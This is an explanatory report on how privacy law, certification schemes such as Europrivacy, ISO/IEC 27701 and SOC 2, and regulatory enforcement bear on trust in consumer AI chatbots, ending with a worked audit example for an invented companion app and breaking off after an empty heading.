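# Privacy Certification, Privacy Enforcement and Trust in Consumer AI Services

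## What privacy law asks of AI services, and how checking is meant to create trust

Consumer AI services are products that the public uses directly, such as chatbots, companion apps and voice assistants. People confide in them about symptoms, debts, quarrels and work, and the companies behind them store the conversations. Privacy law limits how companies may use them, and outside bodies check compliance in two ways. In certification, an independent body audits how a company handles personal data and confirms in writing that the handling meets published criteria. In enforcement, a public regulator investigates and can order changes or impose a fine. For most users, the easiest assurance to find is the company's own, in its privacy policy and help pages.

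### What a user cannot see

Chatbot services nearly always train on users' conversations by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appear to do so. For OpenAI alone, the Stanford team had to piece the answer together from six documents. Opting out, where a company allows it, can also do less than the user expects. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), by the Grenoble law professor Theodore Christakis, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. At OpenAI and at xAI, the maker of Grok, a user who has opted out can still put an entire conversation back into the training pool by clicking thumbs-up on a reply. Google controls Gemini's chat history and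 training with the same switch, so users who want to keep their past chats must also accept training.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal details first, but acknowledged that sensitive ones can get through. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes a rough location. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who turn the setting on. Every provider in Christakis's comparison reserves the right to have people read chats, and users typically can't find out whether anyone has opened a particular one.

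Storage times vary widely, and users may not realize which choices determine them. Anthropic keeps Claude chats in its back-end systems for 30 days if the user has turned training off and for up to five years if not, though deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Deletion is the hardest thing to observe. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat leaves the account at once and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to retain consumer chats, including deleted ones. Users who deleted chats that summer saw the same screen as users had a year earlier,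 so they could not tell from it whether their chats would be retained. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept some data from the preceding months, as it disclosed in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

Christakis and the Stanford team worked from public documents and app screens and did not audit any company's systems. Even specialists therefore don't know whether the companies' servers do what the companies declare.

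### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the fullest set of duties. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. A controller remains responsible when it hires a processor, a contractor that handles data on its behalf.

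Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Storing a chat so that the user can come back to it is easy to justify, since the user asked for that service. Training is harder to justify, and companies often rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, the company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary to it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The campaign group Privacy International argued in *Large language models and data protection* that indiscriminate scraping of the web for training data fails this test, partly because hardly anyone before 2022 could have expected such a use. Chat data is somewhat different, since users at least know that they are typing into a company's product. But they also type in their medical histories, and the GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a further ground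 applies, such as explicit consent.

The EU may settle part of this argument in the companies' favour. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI and would narrow the definition of personal data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition but accepted the use of legitimate interest for AI. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Daten-Omnibus* that providers already rely on legitimate interest, so the new article would mainly write a disputed practice into law. The Vienna campaign group noyb objected in its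 statement *AI* that the change creates "massive loopholes". Parliament expects to fix its own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text before any of this becomes law.

Project Lily raises the most questions about the duty of transparency. When a controller collects data, it must tell people what it will use the data for, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies before any transfer and must be assessed from the controller's point of view. Constantin concluded that it does not matter that a contractor cannot work out who wrote a prompt, because OpenAI owed users the information when it collected the conversation. A regulator would still have to apply that reasoning to the actual notices. When 404 Media, Cox's outlet, asked OpenAI where it had told users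 about human readers, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page.

Google is more direct, warning users on its Gemini privacy pages not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis considers this the best disclosure among the five services but still insufficient, because a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in 2024 that a controller must not make users responsible for what they type.

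Minimisation means collecting only the data that a purpose needs, and a companion rule limits how long a company may keep it. Both are hard to apply to chatbots because nobody can restrict in advance what a person will write in an open text box, and developers who are short of fresh training text have a strong incentive to keep all of it. In practice, the duty matters most after collection, when a company decides what to filter out before training and how soon to delete the rest. Of the six developers, only Microsoft had policies that described removing specific identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training on them.

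Users can also ask for a copy of their data, demand its erasure in many circumstances, and object to a use that rests on legitimate interest, which the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. These rights work for stored chats much as they do for an email account, but they mostly do not work for a trained model, which holds no separate record of one person's conversation that an engineer could find and delete. An opt-out protects future chats but cannot reliably undo what a model has already learned, so objecting before training is far more effective than objecting afterwards.

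Before a service opens, the controller must write an impact assessment if the planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must set out the risks and the measures against them, and the controller must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce a high risk. The GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments, so users seldom learn what they contain. Children get extra protection where an online service relies on consent, because they can consent alone only from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which cannot be below 13. In 2025 King and colleagues found that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in, and that Microsoft did not train on them. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not verify ages. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from 13 and published no separate rule for teenagers' chats, so the team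 inferred that both probably train on them by default.

The US has no general federal privacy statute. The main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that breaks its own privacy policy has deceived its customers, but it can comply much more easily if it openly announces broad uses of their data. California's Consumer Privacy Act goes further and gives residents rights to know, correct and delete their data, to stop its sale, and to limit the use of sensitive information, but it does not forbid collection. By 2025, King and colleagues counted 19 more states with consumer privacy laws, generally weaker than California's. The FTC had by then made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, but had taken no privacy action against a large chatbot developer.

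### Who checks, when, and who pays

| Form of checking | Who checks | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Nobody outside the company | No outside check before publication | The company, and very little |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | Before it issues the certificate, then at intervals until renewal | The company, in fees to the certification body |
| Enforcement | A data protection authority, or in the US the FTC or a state | Usually after a complaint, a breach or a press report | The public, through the regulator's budget; the company pays any fine |

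A privacy policy is a self-declaration, and so is a help page that promises deletion within 30 days. Certification under the GDPR adds an outside assessment, but it is voluntary. According to the EDPB's *GDPR certification* (2026), a leaflet for companies, a company applies to a certification body, which assesses it, awards the certificate and monitors the company until renewal. Accreditation is the official confirmation that the certification body is competent and independent. A national regulator or the EDPB must approve the certification criteria. The body sets its own fees, which depend on the company's size, the complexity of the processing and the scope of the certificate, meaning the exact activity it covers. Because companies pay the body that assesses them, careless certification bodies may attract the companies with the most to hide.

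The three forms support one another. A regulator can test a company's published promise, which matters most in the US, where breaking the promise is often the offence. The EDPB also recommends certificates to companies as evidence, in an investigation, that they took the appropriate steps. Seals are therefore partly for regulators, and a company may have good reason to buy one even if its users never notice it.

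### How a check could produce trust

The argument begins with information asymmetry, because the provider knows how it treats the data and the user does not. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed what this can do to a market, with used cars as the example. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, a "lemon", offer only an average price. Owners of sound cars then withdraw, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Similarly, a service that spends money on short data retention and limited human access earns nothing for it if users cannot distinguish it from one that merely claims the same.

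A signal can repair this, under a condition that a little arithmetic makes plain. Suppose a share λ of providers is bad. Good providers carry a privacy seal with probability γ and bad ones with probability β. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a provider with the seal is good is

(1 − λ)γ / [(1 − λ)γ + λβ]

Suppose 60 percent of providers are bad and every good one has the seal. If a third of the bad ones also have it, a provider with the seal has a two in three chance of being good. If all the bad ones have it, the chance is 40 percent, the same as if there were no seal. The seal is informative only to the extent that β, the share of bad providers that have it, is smaller than γ, the share of good providers that have it.

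β stays small only if certification costs bad providers more than good ones, a logic Michael Spence worked out in the 1970s with university degrees as the signal. The certification fee can't create this difference, because it rises with a company's size and complexity, which have nothing to do with honesty. A high fee therefore keeps out small companies and lets in rich dishonest ones. The difference has to come from the audit. A provider that already deletes chats on schedule needs only to produce the evidence. One that doesn't must either rebuild its systems, and so earn the seal, or deceive the auditor, which is expensive only if the auditor checks carefully.

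A self-declaration has no such built-in difference, because a dishonest company can write "we delete your chats within 30 days" as easily as an honest one. Enforcement creates the difference by penalizing only false claims. If a false claim brings in 10 million euros and the fine would be 20 million, lying is profitable on average as long as the regulator has less than an even chance of finding out. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a high maximum fine doesn't raise the odds of detection, which depend on the regulator's staff and on luck, including leaks like that of the internal documents behind the Project Lily story.

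*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use such signals sensibly. Its 330 participants each made 30 judgments about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were low-quality. Some participants saw an accuracy label on each system, but a third of the low-quality systems also scored high. Without labels, people delegated too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common. With labels, they avoided most of the low-quality systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of such systems. The improvement was smaller when nine of the ten systems were low-quality.

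The experiment is encouraging for seals only up to a point, because its labels were about accuracy and were never forged, and participants learned after every round whether the answer was right. Chatbot users get no such feedback on privacy, and may never learn that a contractor read a conversation or that a deleted chat was kept. Poor seals can therefore last much longer in this market than bad labels would in the experiment.

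### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a service, and trustworthiness is whether the service deserves that reliance. The EDPB's leaflet offers companies a way to "build trust and credibility". This phrase covers only trust, and a seal could build just as much of it in a careless service.

People's trust in chatbots already seems to have little to do with the facts. Christakis cites a British study in which 76 percent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 62 percent of US users of generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical questions with a chatbot. Others hold back and miss help they could safely have had. Christakis thinks both errors occur because the product gives users too little to judge by. Information alone may not correct the second error. In a further condition of the experiment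 by Erlei and colleagues, participants could see exactly which systems were good, but they still handed over only about 58 percent of their decisions, although those systems were right nine times in ten.

The sensible goal is for people to trust a service as much as it deserves, which sometimes means trusting it less. Someone who read about Project Lily in September and stopped telling ChatGPT about a colleague's illness now trusts the service less but understands it better. In a survey that measured only confidence, that change would look like harm.

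The service can also improve the match by changing how it works. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and similar topics, with no training, no advertising, strict retention rules, very little human access, and encryption that limits what the company's own staff can read. This would replace some promises with technical limits, so users would have to take less on faith. Someone outside the company would still have to confirm that the limits work.

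## What each certificate covers, and how to choose one

An AI company that wants an outsider to confirm its promises can choose among several certificates, whose logos look much alike on a website. The most important difference is what the auditor examines. GDPR certification covers a processing activity, meaning something a company does with personal data, such as storing chats or picking some of them for training. The best-known international certificates follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and cover a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and internal checks. A company can have an excellent management system and still use its customers' chats unlawfully.

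### What each auditor examines

| Document | Object of the audit | Auditor | Yardstick | Duration | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR certification | One or more processing activities | Accredited certification body, or the regulator itself | Criteria with approval from a national regulator or the EDPB | Up to three years, renewable | Evidence of compliance, and a factor in any fine |
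| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy management system | Certification body | The ISO/IEC standard | Three years, with yearly checks | No special status under the GDPR |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security management system | Certification body | The ISO/IEC standard | Three years, with yearly checks | No special status under the GDPR |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Certification body | The ISO/IEC standard | Three years, with yearly checks | No special status under the GDPR |
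| SOC 2 report | Controls around a particular service | Accounting firm | Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | None: it describes a past date or period | None of its own; customers ask for it in contracts |

Suppose a chatbot company keeps conversations for five years when it uses them for training. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would look at how well it protects them. The company has to list the risks to its information, decide how to treat each one, and explain which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies, such as encryption and access limits. The auditor checks that it does all this and keeps doing it. The audit does not cover whether the company should keep conversations for that long.

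ISO/IEC 27701 covers privacy more directly than ISO/IEC 27001 because it adds duties about personal data. The company must record why it uses the data, on what legal basis and when it will delete it, and the auditor checks for those records and for signs that staff follow them. But the company decides how long to keep the data, and the auditor does not judge whether a regulator would accept that period. Until October 2025, a company could get this certificate only on top of ISO/IEC 27001. The current edition removed that condition, so a company with the privacy certificate may not have the security one.

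ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The company must assess how its AI systems could affect people and must manage the origin and quality of its training data. An auditor might well ask whether the company has considered the risk that a model repeats part of a user's conversation, but privacy is only one of the topics the standard covers.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. The company describes its controls, and the accounting firm judges whether they meet the criteria. Security is the only compulsory category, so the company can choose to leave privacy out. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, which makes it much more useful. Companies normally show the full report only to business customers who promise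 confidentiality, so chatbot users cannot read it.

Only a GDPR auditor has to judge the five-year period itself. Under Europrivacy, the most prominent GDPR scheme, the auditor checks the legal basis of each operation. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), the scheme's latest criteria add a test for companies that reuse data for a further purpose. They must assess that use separately, show that it is lawful and document why it is compatible with the original purpose. This applies to a company that collects chats to answer questions and later trains on them. If a company relies on consent, users must also be able to withdraw it without penalty. A service that took away people's chat history when they refused training might have trouble passing.

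Auditors for the two kinds of certificate also follow different rules. A body that issues GDPR certificates needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, processes and services. Bodies that issue ISO/IEC 27001 or 27701 certificates work under ISO/IEC 17021, which is for management systems. Even a flawless ISO/IEC 27701 audit therefore cannot produce a GDPR certificate. The consultancy TechGDPR reported that Croatia's regulator has warned companies not to confuse the two, and the Austrian law firm DORDA makes the same distinction in its advice to clients.

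### How narrow a certificate can be

Certificates differ in what they cover. DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2024), an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate for Evrotrust Technologies in Sofia, covers the company's management system until October 2027. Europrivacy's *Certificate details* (2026) records a GDPR certificate for a Bonn company that collects licence and replanting fees on behalf of plant breeders. It covers the use of personal data to issue one document about harvested crops, the "Erntegut-Bescheinigung", but not the company's payroll, website or marketing.

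GDPR schemes call this certified activity the target of evaluation. Europrivacy tells applicants that the law doesn't allow it to certify a whole company at once, or even a whole management system. It presents this as an advantage because applicants can start with their priority activities and add others later. This is sensible for a company that plans to keep adding activities, but a chatbot company could also certify its account registration, leave training for later, and truthfully advertise a European seal.

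Resillion (2026), one of the bodies that issue Europrivacy certificates, requires holders who use the logo to name the target of evaluation and to avoid misleading people about the scope. It can suspend or end a certificate for misuse. These requirements help people who follow the link from the logo, but most users of a consumer app probably won't.

The auditor's name doesn't settle the matter either, since DNV issues both ISO certificates and GDPR certificates.

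### The EDPB register

The EDPB's public list of approved schemes, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in August 2026, but there are fewer schemes to choose from. At least two entries, from Greece and Germany, are rules for accrediting certification bodies. Fourteen are sets of certification criteria, and several of these are versions of the same scheme. Europrivacy has three, and the Dutch company Brand Compliance and the German company EuroPriSe have two each. Grouped by owner, the fourteen sets make ten schemes.

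Five of the fourteen sets have European Data Protection Seal status, and they belong to those three owners. Europrivacy got its first approval in October 2022. The EDPB issued opinions on EuroPriSe in July 2024 and on Brand Compliance in December 2024, and the two newest Europrivacy sets date from April 2026. The seal is valid in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The other nine sets are national, and some are open only to companies in one country.

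None of the fourteen is written for AI. The specialised ones cover cloud services, processors or international transfers. CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), the French regulator's map of schemes, also shows one for human resources data but none for AI. The map includes French certificates for data protection officers and training providers, but these certify people's skills and courses, not any use of personal data.

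Europrivacy advertises its scheme as suitable for AI, and Resillion lists AI among the processing it can certify. This is accurate in the limited sense that the general criteria apply to almost any activity. The 2022 version came with extra checks for particular sectors and technologies, but the EDPB never approved them, and the documents it assessed in 2026 no longer included them. An auditor certifying a chatbot under the European seal would therefore use the same approved criteria as for the plant breeders' fees. Those criteria cover legal basis, sensitive data, users' rights and security. The EDPB's account of them mentions nothing specific to language models, such as how to honour an erasure request after a model has been trained on a conversation.

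The owner of Europrivacy sells a certificate for AI. Europrivacy's *Certification Schemes* lists it as "AIA Cert", with the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the OECD's principles as its standards. It is not a GDPR certificate, although it appears on the same page as the official seal.

Even fewer certificates are open to the company behind a consumer chatbot, because that company is normally a controller. EuroPriSe certifies only processors, and the German cloud scheme AUDITOR certifies mostly processors. No set of criteria comes from Ireland, where several large technology companies have their EU base. According to the EDPB register, Luxembourg's national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, excludes processing aimed specifically at children under 16, so it would not cover a companion app for younger teenagers. For a service that operates across Europe, this leaves two realistic candidates,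 the current version of Europrivacy and Brand Compliance's BC 5701:2024.

### What changed for Europrivacy in April 2026

On 15 April 2026 the EDPB adopted two opinions on Europrivacy. Opinion 14/2026 approved version 82 of the general criteria and opened them to companies outside the EEA that fall under the GDPR because they offer services to people in the EEA or monitor their behaviour. Until then, a chatbot company outside the EEA could apply only through a European subsidiary. CNPD, the Luxembourg regulator that had submitted the criteria, described the newly approved instruments in its announcement, *International data transfers* (2026), as the first through which organisations outside the EEA could formally show compliance.

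Foreign applicants also need a report on their country's law. If the country has no adequacy decision, meaning a finding by the European Commission that its law protects personal data well enough, a legal expert must report on whether national law and practice would stop the company from meeting its GDPR obligations. The report must also conclude that the law limits people's data protection rights no further than is necessary in a democratic society. If the company can't demonstrate compatibility, the certification body must stop at the application stage, before any audit. This could be the hardest part of the process for a Chinese chatbot company without a European subsidiary. If an adequacy decision covers the activity, a simplified report is enough, and the EU-US Data Privacy Framework may offer American companies that route.

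Every applicant must also appoint a data protection officer, even where the GDPR does not require one, and report on the national rules that apply on top of the GDPR. For a foreign company, these rules depend on where its users live, so a chatbot offered across Europe would have to address, for instance, each country's age of consent for data processing. A foreign applicant must also designate an office or representative in the EEA, put the contact details on its website and give regulators its processing records on request.

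Version 82 of the criteria is replacing version 60. Certification bodies must finish pending version 60 cases by the end of 2026 and can't issue new certificates under that version afterwards. Existing certificates run for their full three years, so the replacement will be complete by the end of 2029. The registry entry for the Bonn company gives the scheme version as 77, which is neither of the two versions that the EDPB approved. That number belongs to the scheme's general specification, and the entry doesn't state which criteria the auditor applied.

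The second decision, the EDPB's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), concerns data that leaves the EEA. The GDPR allows transfers to a country without an adequacy decision only with safeguards. Certificates have been one of the permitted safeguards since 2018, but companies mostly used standard contract clauses written by the European Commission. InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026) described the certificate route as entirely theoretical until April.

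The new criteria are for recipients outside the EEA to whom the GDPR does not apply directly. Suppose a chatbot company's European subsidiary wants to send conversations to a contractor abroad, whose staff will rate the replies. PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026) describes the steps. The contractor first gets the certificate, and the auditor can use fake data to test some of the criteria. The contractor then signs binding commitments to the subsidiary. It must accept audits by European regulators, process the data only while the certificate is valid, and return or delete the data if it loses the certificate. The transfer can begin only after these steps, and the auditor repeats the tests that used fake data at the next yearly check. The certificate can cover one transfer or several closely related ones, but not processing for which the contractor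 and another controller are jointly responsible.

The general Europrivacy seal can't be used for data transfers, as Opinion 14/2026 makes clear, so CNPD's announcement that the seal "can now be used" for them is easy to misread. A chatbot company that holds the general seal still needs another legal route for sending data to its contractors, unless the contractors get the importers' certificate themselves. Even then, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) point out in *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*, the exporter must verify that the certificate is valid, covers the particular transfer and is sufficient in the circumstances.

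### What a certificate does in law

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, certification does not reduce a company's responsibility to comply with the regulation, and regulators keep all their powers. For example, Italy's data protection authority could investigate a chatbot the day after its certification and order the company to stop training on users' data. The regulator can also withdraw the certificate, or have the certification body do so, if the company no longer meets the requirements.

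In such a case, the certificate can serve as evidence, and regulators must also take it into account when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. This helps careful companies and possibly careless ones too, depending on how much weight a regulator gives to an audit it did not conduct. The GDPR also sets fines of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the certification rules themselves.

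An EDPB approval also covers less than companies' publicity may suggest. The board approves a scheme's criteria, and has stated that this does not mean it approves the methods auditors use to test them. It does not examine individual applicants. The phrase "EU-approved seal" is therefore fair when it refers to the criteria, but it would be misleading to describe a certified chatbot that way.

A general GDPR certificate gives users no new rights. Under the importers' certificate, however, the foreign recipient must agree that the people whose data it receives can enforce the certification rules against it directly. This matters because the GDPR itself may not apply to that company.

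ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports don't have this status. Their force comes mostly from contracts, in which a business customer can require a supplier to keep them up to date. In the US, a company that claims a certificate it doesn't have risks an FTC case for deception.

### How many certificates exist, and who has them

Nobody appears to publish the total number of certificates issued. The EDPB's register counts schemes, not the certificates issued under them. A Europrivacy certificate becomes valid only once it appears in the scheme's official registry, but the registry shows no overall figure and requires at least three characters to search. GDPR-CARPA certificates are in a separate directory, according to Grant Thornton Luxembourg's *About GDPR-CARPA*.

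The number is probably small. EY Luxembourg (2026) described itself in January as one of "the very few entities in Europe" able to issue the European seal, and the law firm ECIJA wrote in *Certifying compliance with the GDPR is already a reality* that GDPR certification had so far attracted little attention.

None of the known certificate holders is a consumer AI service. They include the plant breeders' agent and Optasia, which Europrivacy says has received two certificates, one of them for its airtime credit service. esPublico holds one as a processor, for software that public authorities use to manage their paperwork. Europrivacy's *New European Data Protection Seal delivered to Aindo* reports a certificate for a start-up that generates artificial health data, the closest of these to AI. A large chatbot company would have good reason to advertise a European seal, so the lack of such an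 announcement among these suggests that no such company has one, though only a search of the registries by company name could settle it.

A likely explanation for this is that the auditor would have to decide whether legitimate interest justifies training on chats. Regulators and campaigners still dispute that question, and the EU may soon change the law on it. If a certification body approved the practice, a regulator could reject it soon afterwards, and if it refused, it would lose the customer. Eligibility can't be the reason, because a provider with a subsidiary in the EEA could in principle have applied under the 2022 criteria.

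### Certificates outside Europe

| Scheme | Object of the audit | Auditor | Yardstick | Duration | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global CBPR | A company's privacy policies and practices for data that crosses borders | "Accountability agent" with the forum's approval | The forum's programme requirements | One year | Accepted for transfers by some members, not by the EU |
| PrivacyMark (Japan) | The whole company | JIPDEC, a foundation, and partner bodies | Japanese standard JIS Q 15001 | Two years | Voluntary |
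| ISMS-P (South Korea) | Management system for security and personal data | Korea Internet & Security Agency and partner bodies | Government criteria | Three years, with yearly checks | Voluntary, though large online services must hold the security-only version |
| Data Protection Trustmark (Singapore) | The organisation's data protection practices | Independent assessment body | Singapore Standard SS 714, since 2025 | Three years | Voluntary |
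| Personal information protection certification (China) | Processing activities, including exports of data | State-approved certification body | National standards and specifications | Three years | One of three legal routes for exporting data |

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system is the closest thing to an international privacy certificate. It grew out of an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation scheme and has issued certificates under its new name since June 2025. Its members include the US, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Japan and Singapore accepted the older Asia-Pacific version as a basis for sending data abroad. CIPL's *Certifications, Seals and Marks under the GDPR* (2017) considered certificates as transfer tools in Europe before the GDPR took effect, and in March 2026 CIPL, a think tank, published a comparison of updated Global CBPR requirements with the GDPR. Global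 CBPR requires companies to give notice and offer choices, but it does not require a legal basis for every use of data, as the GDPR does. Training chatbots on users' chats by default, with an opt-out in the settings, is therefore easier to reconcile with Global CBPR than with the GDPR.

Unlike EU certification, Japan's PrivacyMark covers the entire company, so a provider can't certify a low-risk part of its business and leave out its chatbot. But an auditor who has to cover everything from recruitment files to customer support may spend little time on any one product.

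South Korea's ISMS-P is a single management system certificate for security and privacy. In December 2025, the authorities announced plans to make it compulsory for important systems and to tighten the audits. Singapore's trustmark, which became a national standard in 2025, also covers the organisation as a whole.

In China, certification matters mainly for data exports. Under rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, it is available only for medium-sized exports, broadly those covering up to a million people in a year, or far fewer if the data are sensitive. Larger exports need a government security assessment. Sending a popular chatbot's conversations with Chinese users abroad would probably exceed the limit.

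### Choosing by purpose

A provider that wants to prove to regulators and users that its chatbot handles conversations lawfully should get a European seal, because no other certificate in the first table requires the auditor to check this. If the provider has no establishment in the EEA, Europrivacy is the only European seal it can get. A provider that serves users in a single country could consider a national scheme. GDPR-CARPA, for example, requires a new assurance audit every year the certificate is valid, but only companies in Luxembourg can apply.

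Businesses that buy access to a model for their own staff or customers usually worry first about leaks, so ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report are the natural minimum. They should ask whether the SOC 2 report includes the privacy category and whether it covers the product they are buying, since a provider may have had its business platform audited but not its free app. ISO/IEC 27701 is a useful addition where the provider will act as their processor. A EuroPriSe certificate, if the provider could get one, would give more evidence about the processing itself.

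ISO/IEC 42001 suits a company that has to show customers it manages AI risks in general, but it is a weak reason to trust the company with a medical history. A contractor abroad that receives conversations from Europe could consider the importers' version of Europrivacy if it has many European clients, because one audit may help with all of them. A contractor with one client will probably find the standard clauses cheaper. In Asia, the local certificate is often the one customers recognise, but Global CBPR is better for a company that moves data among several member countries.

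A company that has chosen GDPR certification must still decide which activities to certify first, and the cheapest to audit are rarely the most useful. Account registration is simple to audit, but hardly anyone worries about it. Training, human review and deletion are harder and more expensive to audit, but users can't observe them. People would therefore learn more from a first certificate covering those three than from one covering everything else the company does.

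## How an audit for a privacy certificate works

A company that wants a certificate for its training, human review and deletion has to let an outside auditor examine all three. The procedure for the European seal Europrivacy is public. Europrivacy (2024) marks its general specification as confidential but posts it on its training website, and the certification body Resillion (2026) publishes the rules it adds. In March 2026, Resillion said its Dutch company was still awaiting accreditation. The scheme lets a certification body carry out assessments while it waits, but the body can't issue official GDPR certificates until it is accredited.

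Wren, an invented companion chatbot, illustrates the procedure. A company in Utrecht runs it for two million users across Europe, who talk to it about loneliness, illness and their love lives. The company started with an American supplier's language model and trains it further every month on users' recent chats. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for this training and keeps copies of those chats for three years. Users must be at least 16.

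### Drawing the boundary

The company and the certification body begin by describing the target of evaluation. They give it a clear title, diagram how personal data flows through it, mark where the processing starts and ends, and list every contractor involved. The company must justify leaving out any processing that is interdependent with the rest.

Wren's company could propose "Wren conversations, from message to deletion", which would cover the stored chats, the contractors who read some of them, the monthly training and the erasure of old data. Or it could propose "Wren account management", which covers email addresses, dates of birth, passwords and payments. In the diagram for this narrower target, the processing starts when someone signs up and ends when the company closes the account. Conversations appear, if at all, as a link to another system. The company could justify excluding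 them by pointing out that accounts would work the same way if it never trained on chats.

The certification body makes the final decision on the scope, and it must refuse one that users could misinterpret. One auditor could reasonably reject the account-only proposal because people will assume that a seal on a companion app covers the companion, while another could accept it because the title is accurate. If the body accepts the proposal, the auditor will not examine Wren's training.

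The narrow scope also makes the audit easier. Europrivacy has extra checks for high-risk processing, which includes any use of sensitive data such as health information. Processing Wren's conversations clearly counts as high-risk, so the auditor would have to apply the full list of checks. Processing account data probably doesn't, so the auditor could skip the extra checks and accept an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in place of the scheme's own security checks.

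In its application, the company must disclose whether a consultant helped it prepare. A certification body can't certify a company that it has advised in the previous two years. It may decline applicants that are in litigation over data protection, rely heavily on contractors they can't control, or would be too complex to assess, which could rule out some of the largest chatbot companies. If the certification body accepts the application, it estimates the work mainly from the number of criteria and sites. The company must pay whether or not it gets the certificate.

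### What the auditor asks for

Each criterion comes with suggested evidence. The table draws on the outgoing version 60 of the core criteria (Europrivacy, 2024). The last column shows how much of each topic would remain if Wren's company certified only its accounts.

| Topic | What the company must show | Evidence the auditor can request | In the account-only scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An assessment that any further use of the data is lawful, and notice to users about it | Records of the new use and of messages to users, with dates | No |
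| Legal basis | A written assessment of lawfulness, less than 12 months old at the first audit | The assessment, and an interview with the data protection officer | For account data |
| Retention | A stated period, or the criteria for setting it, and a way to erase data it no longer needs | Privacy notice, deletion rules | For account data |
| Erasure | A working procedure, a dated log of requests, and notice to others who received the data | The procedure, and records of past requests if there are any | For account data |
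| Children | A clear age limit, a question about age, and a block or parental consent below the age of consent | Sign-up screens, a demonstration | Yes |

A company that relies on legitimate interest to process personal data must describe that interest in writing, and its data protection officer or a legal expert must conclude that users' rights do not override it. The auditor's main evidence is therefore a document the company commissioned and an interview with the officer who may have written it. The auditor must also judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate using the certification body's own method, but the body decides how rigorous that assessment is.

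Wren's legal basis would fail because legitimate interest is not among the ten possible justifications the criteria list for sensitive data. Only explicit consent plausibly fits a message about depression, and Wren's company has never asked for it. According to the EDPB, Version 82 also requires safeguards suited to the nature and risks of such data.

The auditor must also confirm in the report that the company keeps personal data no longer than necessary. A company that trains every month on recent chats will have trouble explaining why it still needs chats from three years ago.

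An audit would rate Wren's protection of children more favorably than it should. Version 60 requires a procedure for asking users' age, and Wren asks for a date of birth, but a 13-year-old can type in an earlier year. To find out how often this happens, the company would have to guess users' ages from their conversations, which would itself intrude on their privacy.

### Documents, interviews and tests

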